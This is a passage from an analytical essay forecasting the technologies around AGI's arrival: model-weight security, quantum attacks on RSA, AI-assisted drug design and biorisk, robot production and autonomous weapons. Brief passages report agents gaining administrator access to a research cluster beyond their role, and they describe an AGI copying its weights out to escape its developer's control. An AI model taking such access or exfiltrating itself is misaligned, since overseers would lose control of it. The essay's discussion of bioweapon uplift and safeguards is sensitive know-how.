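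If the nearest rival is six months behind, good security leaves the developer as the only holder of AGI for about six months, but a rival that steals the weights on the first day has AGI immediately. Six months could matter enormously in an intelligence explosion. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of a leading American model.

Someone who stole an AGI's weights would still need chips to run it, but far fewer than it takes to train one. In the earlier example, the training cluster could run about 350,000 AI workers. With 1% as many chips, the thief could run about 3,500, enough for a serious research programme or hacking operation.

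OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company encrypts Astra's saved versions and has tightened controls on who can use them. Encryption protects stored files, but the chips running the model normally have to use decrypted weights, and staff need enough access to run and improve it. In a 2024 report, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, counted 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, including bribing employees and tampering with hardware before delivery.

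An AI inside the company could also steal the weights. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. An AGI that copied its weights to outside computers could escape its developer's control, which is one route to an AI takeover.

Security matters less if other developers are close behind or if someone publishes an equally good model. Open-weight models now trail the leading models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If open-weight AGI followed the first AGI by the same interval, even perfect security would keep AGI in a few hands for only four to seven months.

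### Quantum computers and encryption

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number, which in RSA-2048 is 617 digits long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered a quantum algorithm that finds these primes efficiently. Building a large enough machine is hard because qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors, so many physical qubits are needed to produce each reliable one.

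In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million noisy qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, reduced the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. In February 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum proposed a design with fewer than 100,000 qubits, though it requires connections between distant qubits, which are harder to build. IBM's Condor chip of 2023 had 1,121 qubits. From there, the number would have to double about every five months to reach a million in four years, or about every seven months to reach 100,000. To reach a million in 24 years, it would have to double about every two and a half years. The machine would also need low error rates and the ability to run for days without interruption.

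In a 2024 survey for the Global Risk Institute, 32 experts estimated the chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048 would exist within ten years. Their average estimate was between 19% and 34%, depending on how one reads the ranges they chose. If the yearly chance is constant, these averages correspond to median waits of about 33 and 17 years. The earlier formula for two median waits gives such a machine an 11–19% chance of preceding AGI if AGI's median wait is four years, and a 42–59% chance if it is 24 years. Engineers still have to build the machine in stages, so the first range is probably too high and the second too low. A quantum computer that breaks RSA-2048 is therefore unlikely to arrive before AGI if AGI comes early, but more likely than not to do so if AGI comes late.

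Post-quantum encryption, the replacement for methods such as RSA, runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Under a draft timetable, it would discourage the use of RSA-2048 after 2030 and prohibit it after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to finish their most important changes by 2031 and the rest by 2035. If AGI arrived in 2030, this transition would still be under way. By 2050 the deadlines would be long past, though some old equipment would probably still use RSA.

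Some information is at risk before any machine can break its encryption, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. If an organisation keeps using RSA until 2035 and its last messages must stay secret for 15 years, those messages are safe only if nobody can break RSA before 2050.

AI might also break encryption without a quantum computer. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum encryption, in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor, after finding a mathematical weakness that others had missed. AI that is very good at mathematics might find similar weaknesses in the methods now replacing RSA. It could also help people test those methods before relying on them. Most attackers, though, don't need to break encryption. The agents that entered Hugging Face used software flaws and exposed passwords.

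## Biotechnology

AI already does much of the design work in biology and may do nearly all of it before AGI arrives. The laboratory skill needed to make what AI designs is spreading more slowly, and medical care and public health change more slowly still. A new medicine, for example, takes years to reach patients because it has to be made, tested in people and approved by a regulator. When AGI arrives, there could therefore be a huge number of promising designs, but medical treatment might be only slightly better than it is now.

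### Designing, making and treating

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of those molecules. By 2022 it had predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known. Other programs propose new proteins to do a chosen job.

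Genomes are harder to design. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. Each genome had about 5,000 letters, while the genome of a common gut bacterium has more than four million, so this is still far from designing a living cell.

The AI could not predict which 5% of the designs would work, so the researchers had to make and test them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up computational biology more than drug development, because drug development depends on slow and expensive experiments.

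Laboratory work also requires skills that people learn by practice, such as keeping a cell culture free of contamination. Automated laboratories can do some of this work, but they are expensive and handle a limited range of procedures.

Clinical trials and approval are the slowest stages of development, and they delay only beneficial uses. Making a biological weapon requires laboratory skill but not regulatory approval. If design and laboratory skill improve quickly while medicine does not, harmful uses could become practical before beneficial ones.

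### An AI-designed drug from 2019 to 2030

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three to four years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to choose a target protein and another to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company took about 18 months to go from target to preclinical candidate, a molecule good enough to prepare for human trials. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five years as the industry standard.

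The later dates in the table come from company announcements: Insilico Medicine (2021) for the first human dose, *Insilico Announces Successful Completion of Phase 0 Microdose Trial* (2022) for Phase I, and Insilico Medicine (2026) for Phase III. Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* dates the start of Phase IIa to April 2023, but its *AI Meets IPF* dates it to June.

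| Stage of rentosertib's development | Start | People in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| AI chooses the target | 2019 | None |
| Company selects the molecule and tests it in animals | February 2021 | None |
| Phase 0, a tiny dose in healthy volunteers | November 2021 | Not given |
| Phase I, safety in healthy volunteers | By February 2022 | 78 in the larger published trial |
| Phase IIa, safety and first signs of benefit | April or June 2023 | 71 patients |
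| Phase III, proof of benefit | September 2026 | 320 planned |
| Approval, "under favorable conditions" | Late 2029 to late 2030 | |

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the Phase IIa results. The trial mainly tested safety, and rates of side effects were similar in every group, including placebo. It also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose had gained an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). The 17 on placebo had lost an average of 20.3 millilitres (95% confidence interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6).

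The gap between the groups is about 119 millilitres. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts that gap between slightly below zero and about 250 millilitres, so chance could explain the result. The 98.4 millilitres is the change from the patients' own starting level, although *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* describes it as a gain over placebo. The review also warns that the 18-month figure comes from the industry's own reports.

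Phase III lasts longer because doctors need to see whether the drug slows a decline that takes place over years. Each patient will take it for 52 weeks. The drug may also fail. BIO, a trade association, found that between 2011 and 2020 about 58% of drugs in Phase III went on to an application for approval, and regulators approved about 91% of those. At those rates, rentosertib has roughly a 52% chance of approval.

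If all goes well, the programme will take ten or eleven years in total, of which AI-assisted discovery took a year and a half. Eliminating the discovery stage would speed up the programme by only about a sixth. On the same timetable, a drug whose target AI chose today would reach patients around 2037. Nearly all the new drugs in use at the early date for AGI will therefore be ones already in testing. The late date leaves time for two full development cycles of this length. Treatments meant to lengthen healthy life would need even longer trials.

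Much of the delay, however, has nothing to do with biology. Patients in the two main trials take the drug for a total of 64 weeks, but human testing will last eight or nine years. Two years passed between the last Phase IIa visit and the first Phase III dose. Companies spend such gaps analysing data, raising money, negotiating with regulators and recruiting hospitals, and narrow AI could help with most of that. It could also predict failures earlier. But before a simulation could replace the trials, it would have to predict the results of many real ones, so confidence in it would take years to build.

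More drug candidates will not help much unless there are enough trials to test them. Insilico Medicine selected nine candidates in the first eight months of 2026. BIO's figures imply that about 8% of drugs entering Phase I reach the market, so nine candidates would produce 0.7 approved drugs on average, about a decade later. The Rundown AI's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients* reports that Amodei expects a growing flow of candidates and fears that the system for evaluating them will not keep up.

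### A trial with 153 novices

Uplift is how much a tool improves a person's success at a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, with no teacher or written instructions, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

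The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, runs from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. AI users also got further before they failed, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

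So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence against a smaller effect.

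The trial ended in August 2025, more than a year before Astra and the current Claude models, so it can't show what later models do. The models in the trial often gave wrong answers when a task required analysing DNA sequences, an error that specialised systems have since reduced. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, apparently because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it. That gap may close more slowly than the errors in DNA analysis.

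The trial also left out obstacles and advantages that a real project could have. Success would have been rarer if participants had had to obtain materials, equip a laboratory and join the tasks into one project. But they were novices who worked alone for four hours a day. AI may help experts more, because a trained biologist can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question.

### What the developers' thresholds mean

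Developers set thresholds for biological risk and tighten their safeguards when a model might have crossed one. OpenAI's "High" level means a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic has two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model at CB-1 can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known biological or chemical weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the current test as whether the model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of one.

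| Threshold | Weapons concerned | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "High" | Known | Treated as reached by ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Known | Probably reached by Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | New | Not reached by Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 |

In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the published studies, found many of them speculative, and concluded that existing AI posed no immediate biological risk. In May 2025, Anthropic's *System card* reported that the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous uplift, and had released it with stronger protections. OpenAI took a similar step in July, calling it a precaution and saying it had no definitive evidence that its model could help a novice cause severe harm.

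These decisions are compatible with the trial, which used Claude Opus 4 among other models. The developers said only that they could not rule out a large effect, and neither could Hong and colleagues. A company can reasonably add safeguards because of that uncertainty, but a forecaster needs stronger evidence to estimate how many new attackers AI has created.

Judgements made in 2026 are firmer about known weapons. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, and later did the same for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, which concerns new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

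In the November test of Mythos 5.2, specialists had 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would take 15 working days. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which quotes these results, thezvi agrees that the model did not reach CB-2 but objects that Anthropic has not explained what score would have crossed that threshold. MCNAIR reviewed the evidence for the previous version and found that the judgement relied mostly on tests that need many human experts. Such tests are slow to repeat, which is a problem when new models appear every few weeks.

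Anthropic also reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026, replacing a description about helping moderately resourced teams that include experts. The company called this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet, so verdicts from before and after the change may not be comparable.

A developer can limit who uses a model's biological skills until the model's weights are public. Anthropic sells one model under two names: Fable 5.2, which blocks most biology research tasks, and Mythos 5.2, which approved life scientists can apply to use (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). In September the company said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). Filters can also fail for mundane reasons. Anthropic discovered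 that its filters had not covered contractors' conversations for 11 months (Constantin, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026).

### How experts expect AI to change pandemic risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median expert estimate of 0.3%. The experts then estimated the chance again, assuming AI had reached particular abilities. The last two columns below extend their estimates to the early and late dates for AGI, assuming the same risk every year.

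| Assumption | Risk in 2028 | Over 4 years | Over 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular assumption | 0.3% | 1.2% | 7% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 6% | 30% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 5% | 26% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and DNA orders | 0.4% | 1.6% | 9% |

Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts' estimate of a 1.5% annual risk if AI had this ability does not necessarily apply now, because they were imagining a future they thought unlikely. If their 0.3% estimate averages over futures with and without the ability, they gave the futures with it at most a 20% chance, though the medians may not fit together exactly. They may have assumed that if AI passed the test so early, there would also be AI that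 was dangerous in other ways. The trial with novices ran after o3 passed the test, and participants gained little even though they could use o3. The test apparently measured knowledge that novices could not turn into laboratory results.

The safeguards in the study would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. They include protections against people who trick AI into giving forbidden help, and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. But the experts also assumed that the most capable models would stay private. That assumption may not hold for biology, since open-weight models trail the leading models by only months in hacking. If it fails, protection would depend more on defences outside the AI companies.

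### Defences that could exist by then

Most of the important defences already exist, so protection depends mainly on how widely people deploy them. The lead times below are rough estimates that assume steady funding and political support.

| Defence | Lead time to wide use | Slowest part |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | 1–3 years | Laws in every major supplier country |
| Pathogen surveillance | 1–3 years | Paying for permanent sites and staff |
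| Far-ultraviolet lamps | 3–10 years | Safety evidence, then fitting out buildings |
| Reusable respirators | 1–2 years | Buying and storing enough |
| Vaccine against a new pathogen | 3–12 months to first use | Trials, then manufacture |

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium do this voluntarily, and the consortium estimates that its members hold about 80% of the market. But a determined buyer will look for a supplier in the other 20%, so that share matters far more than its size suggests. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported another weakness, which is that some screening software missed AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. An update caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

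Surveillance gives people more time to respond to an outbreak. Many cities test sewage for particular viruses, but few sites sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. If infections double every four days, an outbreak found three weeks earlier is about one thirty-eighth of the size.

Far-ultraviolet light, at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, inactivates microbes in the air but barely penetrates human skin. In a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour, lamps cut airborne bacteria by about 98%, equivalent to adding 184 air changes an hour. Microbe levels are inversely proportional to the total removal rate, so a much weaker system that added the equivalent of ten air changes an hour to the same room would still cut them by 77% (from 1/3 to 1/13). Shops already sell the lamps, but very few buildings have them, and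 researchers are still studying long-term exposure and the ozone they produce.

Respirators require no new science. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, while officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. A stockpile of reusable rubber respirators, which last for years, would let a country protect its essential workers from the first day of a pandemic, even before anyone had identified the pathogen.

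Covid-19 showed how far an emergency can shorten vaccine development. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine in December, 342 days after the genome appeared. Perfect AI design would have saved two of those days, because the rest went on testing, manufacturing and approval. The trials went quickly because companies overlapped the phases, governments paid for factories in advance, and the disease was so widespread that a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers soon showed. CEPI, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the time to 100 days, mainly by testing vaccines against each family of viruses beforehand. Distribution takes longer still, and a year after the first authorisations, fewer than one in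 ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Unlike most new drugs, all of these defences could be in wide use within four years, but the present pace of deployment gives little reason to expect that. If AGI arrives in 2050, countries will have had time to build the defences into their building codes and health systems, but laboratory skill will also have had more time to spread.

### Mirror life

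Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. Thirty-eight scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, warned in *Science* in December 2024 that nobody should make mirror bacteria because they could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by molecular shape and might fail to respond to mirror bacteria, and the viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack them. Critics doubt that mirror bacteria would find enough food to spread.

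According to the warning, mirror bacteria are at least a decade away, which means the end of 2034 or later. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year and the median wait is four years, there is a 25% chance that it will not have arrived by then. With a median wait of 24 years, the chance is 79%. Mirror life may therefore still be out of reach if AGI arrives early, and AGI could then shorten the remaining work. Governments and funders who want to prevent mirror life would have to agree on which research to avoid before AGI arrives, while the hazard is still hypothetical and few laboratories would have to give anything up.

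## Robots, automated factories and autonomous weapons

An AGI could design a medicine or a virus, but without capable robots it would need people to make it. It would also need people to keep running, because human workers operate power stations, maintain the machines that make chips, and replace parts that break. Robots therefore affect how long AGI would depend on people more than any other background technology does.

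### What AGI would need people for

Computers wear out surprisingly quickly. Meta reported in 2024 that while it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, or about 9 faults per 100 chips per year. If every fault permanently disabled a chip and nobody replaced any, half the chips would fail in a little over seven years. Many faults don't permanently disable a chip, but a failure in the power supply or cooling can stop a whole data centre within minutes.

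An AGI without robots could still get physical work done by directing people. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects this to come first. An AI company could pay millions of people to build and staff factories. An AI could watch through each worker's phone and explain where every part goes, so people who knew nothing about construction could do the job. These workers could stop if they learned of a plan they opposed, but capable robots would remove that check.

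### Robots at work in 2026

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts 5 million industrial robots in use, 9% more than a year earlier (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). Factories installed over 600,000 in 2025, 59% of them in China. Most industrial robots are arms that stay in one place and repeat a few movements. They are becoming more flexible, and The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* describes machines that can switch jobs after a small change to their code. IFR (2026) separately counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

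Humanoid robots are far rarer, and analysts disagree about how many there are. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports that the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026. For the same period, 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026) reports counts of nearly 25,000 by IDC and 36,000 by Frost & Sullivan. Some of the gap may come from robots with two arms on a wheeled base, which only some analysts count as humanoids. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree excludes them from its total of more than 5,500 humanoids shipped in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

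Few humanoids do ordinary work. Counterpoint Research, another analyst, counted over 22,000 shipments in the same half-year. 聯合新聞網's *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強* (2026) reports Counterpoint's breakdown: more than 60% went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, about 19% to guiding visitors and shoppers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. That means about 4,000 went to factories and warehouses. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%, but it may be counting shows and reception desks as commercial.

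Global shipments of humanoid robots rose again in the third quarter, to more than 16,000, mostly because theme parks, shops and other public places bought them to serve visitors. Factories and warehouses were still testing whether humanoids could do useful work, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

Price is no longer the main obstacle to using robots. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500. Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. Even a robot that worked half as fast as a person, for eight hours a day, would take about 250 working days, ignoring repairs and electricity. Companies would be buying such robots in huge numbers if the robots could do the work.

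The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing* (2026) reports that humanoids still lack dexterity and struggle to do varied tasks for long periods without human help. Unitree warns investors in its prospectus that large-scale commercial adoption is uncertain. This warning fits the sales figures, though a company selling shares has good reason to list every risk.

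Much of the hope for better robots rests on robot foundation models, which are AI models that turn camera images and instructions into movements and are trained on many tasks. Their training data often includes recordings of people operating robots by remote control. In November 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence reported that robots using its π*0.6 model had made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. These tests were much harder than a short video demonstration, but the company had given the model extra training on each task. No robot can yet enter an unfamiliar workplace and learn whatever job needs doing.

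Reliability is also much harder to achieve in a factory than in a demonstration. A robot that repeats a one-minute task with a 99% success rate will fail about five times in an eight-hour shift, and someone has to fix each failure. To fail only once in five such shifts, it would need a success rate of 99.96%.

Driverless taxis are further along. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, gave more than 14 million rides in 2025 with a fleet of roughly 2,500 cars, and Baidu runs a similar service in China. Waymo's cars stay within approved areas, and remote staff advise them in confusing situations. The project began at Google in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in 2020. By 2025 the technology worked, but people still drove nearly all the world's taxis.

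### Forecasts for 2030

Market researchers expect humanoid robot shipments to grow about tenfold between 2026 and 2030. Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million in 2030. In April, IDC (2026) forecast more than 510,000, and it has since raised its figure to over 750,000. According to a report carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 a year in China alone, not counting robots that companies build for their own use.

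Targets from companies selling robots are higher and deserve less trust. Elon Musk said in April 2025 that he was confident Tesla would make a million of its Optimus humanoids a year by 2030. Agility Robotics has a factory with a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it makes 150 to 500.

| Source of the figure | Kind of figure | Robots a year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
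| Tesla | Seller's target | 1 million humanoids | 2030 |
| IDC | Market forecast | Over 750,000 humanoids | 2030 |
| Smart Analytics Global | Market forecast | 500,000 humanoids | 2030 |
| Morgan Stanley | Market forecast, China only | 446,000 humanoids | 2030 |
| IFR | Industry association's forecast | 806,000 industrial robots | 2029 |
| Epoch AI | What factories could achieve if demand soars at the end of 2027 | 1.5–3 million humanoids, perhaps 5–10 million | End of 2030 |

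Epoch AI's figures are higher than the market forecasts because it assumes that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work. Production would then depend on how fast factories could expand. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Robot makers could build about 500,000 humanoids a year if they bought the whole present supply. Epoch AI expects planned expansion to raise that limit to between 1.5 and 3 million by 2030. The market forecasts are within the 2030 limit, so whether they come true depends more on whether robots become useful than on whether companies can build enough of them.

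If shipments grow steadily to the levels that Smart Analytics Global and IDC forecast, manufacturers will have shipped between 1.1 and 1.5 million humanoids by the end of 2030. That is about one for every 2,400 to 3,300 workers in the world.

### How fast robots could build more robots

Robots could multiply much faster once they could build robots and factories without human labour. Suppose the robots and factories in an economy take T years to produce their own equal, and everything they produce goes into further growth. The stock then doubles every T years. Starting from N₀ robots, the number after t years is

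N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Going from one million robots to one billion takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That takes about ten years if the number of robots doubles every year, and about 30 if it doubles every three years.

In practice some robots would wear out, and people would want some of the output for themselves. The table shows how long it would take to reach one billion robots given both effects.

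| Assumption | T = 1 year | T = 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing wears out and all output goes into growth | 10 years | 30 years |
| 10% of the stock wears out each year | 11 years | 47 years |
| Half the output goes to other uses | 17 years | 57 years |
| Both | 21 years | Over 200 years |

A stock that doubles every three years grows by 26% a year. If half of the new output goes to other uses and 10% of the stock wears out each year, growth falls to 3%, much like an ordinary economy. A stock that doubles every year would still grow by 40% under the same conditions. Forecasts of explosive growth therefore depend on the doubling time, T, being close to one year.

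*AI 2027* bases its suggested value for T on the fact that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. But weight is a poor guide, because cars cannot make more cars. To reproduce itself, a factory would need machine tools, chips and a power supply, and some of these take much longer to make than the same weight of cars.

Binder uses a better method, based on US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry holds. From these, Binder calculated the fastest the whole economy could grow if machines did all the work. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The result would hardly change if robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they would be only a small part of what the economy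 produced.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce instead of reinvesting it. Binder also estimates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. The simple calculation gives the same rate, since ten doublings in 17 years is about one every 20 months.

Binder's estimate is the best evidence for a T near one year, but it describes an economy that is already fully automated and has the right mix of industries. The present economy has few robots and makes too many consumer goods. Binder expects that if AGI arrived now, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

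### Testing the robot economy

*The industrial explosion*, a 2025 essay from the research group Forethought, argues that growth of this kind could follow AGI and accelerate over time. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide the process into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers, which requires no new robots and so could begin soon after AGI. In the second, robots build more robots without human help, and the doubling calculation applies to this phase. In the third, industry builds products with atomic precision, which depends on molecular manufacturing, a technology that does not yet exist.

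Kokotajlo's account follows the same order but starts much faster. In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI runs special economic zones where governments waive the usual rules, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots of various kinds a month. Kokotajlo expects companies to buy or convert car factories, since robots and cars need similar parts and materials. His main precedent is the Second World War, when American car makers switched to making aircraft. He guesses that superintelligent management could convert factories about five times as fast.

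The wartime figures suggest that industrial production can grow rapidly, but not immediately. Epoch AI found that American fighter plane production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, up from 1.25-fold before it. The country still took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with enormous government spending.

A million robots a month is 12 million a year. Epoch AI thinks human managers could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after a jump in demand, and more than 15 million only if things go unusually well. Kokotajlo's factor of five would shorten those three years to about seven months. But building a new factory takes six to nine months even under good conditions in China, and converting a US car factory takes six to ten. To match the scenario, AI would have to speed up construction and the supply of parts as well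 as management. Kokotajlo bases his factor of five on how much better the best industrialists seem to be than their rivals, which is weak evidence about how fast anyone can install and test heavy machinery. A million robots a month is more believable two or three years after superintelligence than one year after.

### Materials, permits and supply chains

Binder argues that a shortage of materials would slow the robot economy's growth only a little, because mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without much effect. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Kokotajlo looked into several minerals that critics had suggested would run short and found none scarce enough to change his account.

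These replies are stronger on quantity than on timing. A new mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production, however little its product costs. AI could speed up exploration and design, and existing mines could expand sooner, but the delay is still a reason to expect the early doublings to be slow.

Permits could be a greater obstacle if governments wanted them to be. Binder argues that a ban would have to cover the whole world, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be vastly richer than the others. Kokotajlo adds that the wartime examples already include the usual delays from regulation and retraining. They do, but governments cut such delays in wartime because voters and officials accept the emergency. Without a war, or a race that felt like one, people living near a planned factory might have much more power to stop it.

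Supply chains matter most when a robot economy is starting. Input-output tables describe an entire economy, but a special zone would have to import its chips, motors and machine tools from many countries, any of which could stop selling. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* proposed avoiding this dependence with engineered living robots, noting that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days. Nobody yet knows how to make fruit flies do useful factory work, so a robot economy would need the cooperation of many governments until it could make almost everything itself.

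Robots may also remain unable to do some tasks. Binder points out that if robots could do 19 tasks in 20, all the workers they freed could move to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. People would keep some control over the robot economy for as long as it depended on their work, but 20-fold growth takes only a little over four doublings.

### Robots that exist before AGI and those it helps to build

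If AGI arrived at the end of 2030, there would be between one and two million humanoid robots and, if the present growth of 9% a year continued, nearly 8 million industrial robots. AGI could make some of them more useful immediately. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. Binder argues that this shows existing hardware can do skilled work under competent control. If AGI provided that control, a software update could turn robots bought for dancing and research into workers, although many would lack the strength or the hands for heavy jobs.

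Better software would not increase the number of robots, however, and a few million cannot run the world's mines, power stations and chip factories. Nobody knows how many robots it would take to keep just the AGI's own hardware running. If it took 32 million and AGI began with one million, the number would have to double five times. That would take five years if it doubled every year (T = 1) and 15 if it doubled every three years (T = 3), and AGI would depend on people until then.

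An AGI that arrived in 2050 might depend on them only briefly. If there were 1.5 million humanoid robots in 2030 and the number doubled every three years, there would be about 150 million by 2050. Fewer than three more doublings would bring the number to a billion. Those robots would be background technology, built by human companies with the help of narrow AI, and people would have had 20 years to decide who should control them.

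### Weapons that select their own targets

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. By this definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect and fire at incoming missiles by itself. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, searches an area for radar transmitters and dives into any it finds. Machines can easily recognise missiles and radar transmitters, and few civilian objects could be mistaken for them.

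Autonomous attacks on people are harder to document, because someone inspecting a drone's wreckage usually cannot tell whether a person or a program made the final decision. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters, and that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The investigators did not establish that a drone had chosen a human target by itself.

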